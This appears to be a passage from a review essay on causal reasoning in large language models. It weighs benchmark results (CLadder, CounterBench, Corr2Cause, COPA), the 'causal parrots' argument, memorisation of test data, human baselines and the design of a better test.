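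Clarke and colleagues' other main evidence is CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning with abstract variable names. Every OpenAI model they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. They conclude that success on CLadder does not generalise. But it is odd that GPT-3.5 and a reasoning model from 2026 both scored at chance, while the random forest scored 79.1%. A fault in the questions, the answer key or the one-word answer format could also produce this pattern, and having people check the answers would help to rule that out.

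### Models as a source of causal knowledge

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, are more optimistic, but much of their case concerns knowledge rather than formal derivation. It can be set out in three steps:

1. Statistical methods often cannot determine the direction of causation from data alone. The two-variable Corr2Cause item is an example.
2. Researchers therefore rely on experts who know what the variables mean.
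3. Language models can supply some of the same knowledge. Given only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, GPT-4 can usually say which causes the other. The best accuracy on a collection of cause-effect pairs was 97%.

Their own memorisation tests showed that the models had seen at least part of this collection, but they argued that memorisation alone could not explain the models' abilities. For their purposes, it does no harm if a model learned from a textbook that altitude affects temperature, since experts learn many things that way too. But if a model had memorised the collection's answer key, the 97% would overstate how well the method works on new pairs.

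A more serious objection is that the questions about direction covered only pairs already known to be causal. Like COPA, this is a forced choice, so it can't show whether a model would also name a cause when neither variable causes the other, as with ice cream sales and pool attendance.

False alarms matter to anyone who wants to build a causal graph. Ten variables form 45 pairs. If 10 of those pairs have a direct causal link, and a model identifies nearly all of them but also reports a link in 30% of the other 35, about half of the links in its graph will be false. GPT-4's false-alarm rate on the split COPA questions was twice as high, so 30% is not a pessimistic assumption.

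The best reply is that the model can be combined with data. The data can show which variables are unrelated, and the model can then suggest causal directions for the remaining links. This reduces the number of false links, but two variables with a common cause also correlate, so the model still needs to be able to answer that neither causes the other.

Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, took a similar but more cautious view. They thought models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, as a group of experts from different fields might, but could not yet discover new causal knowledge satisfactorily. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that CLadder and the tests by Kıcıman and colleagues only measure whether a model gets the inference right, not whether it can recognise when the evidence doesn't justify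 a causal claim.

### The "causal parrots" argument

*Causal Parrots* starts from Pearl's point that observations alone cannot determine what an intervention would do. Since a language model learns only from observed text, it might seem that it could never answer causal questions. The argument continues as follows:

1. Text is an unusual kind of observation, because it contains statements about what causes what.
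2. A model can therefore learn the answers to causal questions as patterns in text, without working them out from the events themselves.
3. Training rewards a model for reproducing such patterns.
4. When a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the relevant fact was in its training data and giving that fact as the answer minimises its training error.

The last step is a conjecture that doesn't follow from the first three. They show that a model could succeed by repetition, but they don't rule out other ways it could succeed.

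The paper illustrates the idea with chocolate and Nobel prizes. Countries that eat more chocolate have more laureates per person, presumably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, a fair coin decides whether a country is wealthy. A wealthy country then has a 50% chance of high chocolate consumption and, separately, a 50% chance of many laureates. Other countries have neither. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. If every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate, still only a quarter would have many laureates. Consumption and prize data alone would not reveal this, but a reader could learn it from a sentence stating that eating chocolate doesn't lead to Nobel prizes.

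According to the paper, proving the conjecture would require identifying the source of the causal facts in the training data, showing that those facts are the best answers under the training objective, and showing that models actually give them. The paper concedes that the first two steps are practically impossible, or at least extremely difficult, and tests only the third.

Refuting the conjecture would be easier. It would take only one kind of causal question that models answer reliably and whose answers are not in their training data. One of the paper's own experiments comes close. It told models, for example, that one invented thing causes another, using made-up words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and asked what followed. GPT-4 got all six of these questions right, and it could not have learned what a Quab causes from ordinary text.

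A defender could reply that GPT-4 had learned the general pattern that if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z. That is plausible, but it changes the claim, because the model would then be applying a rule to a new case rather than repeating a causal fact. Applying a rule to a new case is at least part of what people mean by reasoning. If "repeating" includes using any rule that appears in text, then a student who solves problems with a textbook method is also repeating.

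The paper offers a different explanation for GPT-4's perfect score on a related set of questions with letters in place of words. An earlier version of the paper was online before GPT-4's training, so the model might have seen the questions. The paper calls this explanation speculative. It is also hard to apply to the CLadder questions that Clarke and colleagues generated in 2026, although GPT-5.5 could have learned from other questions with the same templates.

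### Recall and understanding in people

*Causal Parrots* suggests that learning from measurements can count as understanding, but simply reading the result does not. This standard is too strict for people. Almost everyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer heard or read it rather than finding it out from data, and nobody takes this to mean that they don't understand it.

Whether models can use what they have read matters more. Someone who understands that altitude affects temperature will pack a coat for a mountain walk, and will also know that heating a mountain hut doesn't lower its altitude. Someone who has only memorised the sentence might miss the second point. The same standard is reasonable for models, wherever their knowledge came from. BCOPA-CE partly applies it by checking whether a model changes its answer when the question changes from cause to effect.

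People score high in the few studies that have tested them on formal problems. Yu and colleagues report human scores of 94.5% on Corr2Cause and 94.8% on CLadder. According to Vamosi and Forkert, the CLadder figure comes from three trained graduate students who answered 100 questions. With so few questions, the figure is uncertain by about two points. Yu and colleagues concluded that models were well behind people on many causal tasks, but o3-mini already scored 92.2% on CLadder, and GPT-5.5 has since matched the students.

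These results show that people who know the methods can solve the problems, but not how everyone else would do. Many people would probably take a correlation of −0.66 as a sign that talent makes students lazy, yet they could still understand why a dropped hammer breaks a toe. For the same reason, GPT-4's poor Corr2Cause score in 2023 was weak evidence about its grasp of everyday causes.

The right answer can also be unclear. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 25 puzzles of the kind philosophers use to compare theories of causation. In one, as with the two assassins, event C leads to E and stops event A from doing so. Most people would presumably say that C caused E.

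Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered 14 of the 25 puzzles fully correctly, and o3-mini answered only 2. Both models are now old, and the prompt told them not to state their reasoning. The answer key came from the paper's own definition of a cause, so where philosophers disagree about that definition, a "wrong" answer may reflect a different view of causation rather than a failure to reason.

### Predictions for a new test

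CLadder includes questions that replace facts about the world with nonsense or contradict them, and Qwen3 and GPT-5.5 did about as well on these as on ordinary questions. Qwen3 scored 85.0% on ordinary questions, 83.1% on those with nonsense words and 84.7% on those that conflict with common sense. GPT-5.5 scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on all four of the published sets that Clarke and colleagues tried. If the models only repeated facts about the world, they should have done worse on the nonsense and contradictory questions.

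According to a broader version of the parrot argument, models repeat familiar patterns of wording and calculation. This result does not rule that out, because the nonsense questions use the same templates. If the argument is right, scores should fall when the format changes. They did for the fine-tuned Corr2Cause models, and the CounterBench results would be further support if its questions turn out to be sound.

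If Kıcıman and colleagues are right, models should do well on new pairs of variables when the names are informative and people have written about the subject. They reported that the models' abilities extended to data sets newer than the training data. Their view also suggests that models should give better answers where the relevant mechanisms are well documented. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) found something like this with open-ended counterfactual questions. Models did better on science and technology than on other subjects, though even the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect.

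It now looks less certain that models cannot discover new causal knowledge, a limit Zhang and colleagues described in 2023. In *CausalDS*, the data-analysis test, GPT-6 succeeded on all three attempts at 94.1% of the problems in one set.

Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the question-generating program private, so that models can't learn its patterns, and always comparing models with a simple classifier. A sharper test would do both, and could also use invented names and numbers like those in the coffee example, where the association and the effect of the intervention point in opposite directions. A model that relied on the association would then score below chance, while one that made the right adjustment would score well. Nobody seems to have published such a test of the leading models of late 2026.
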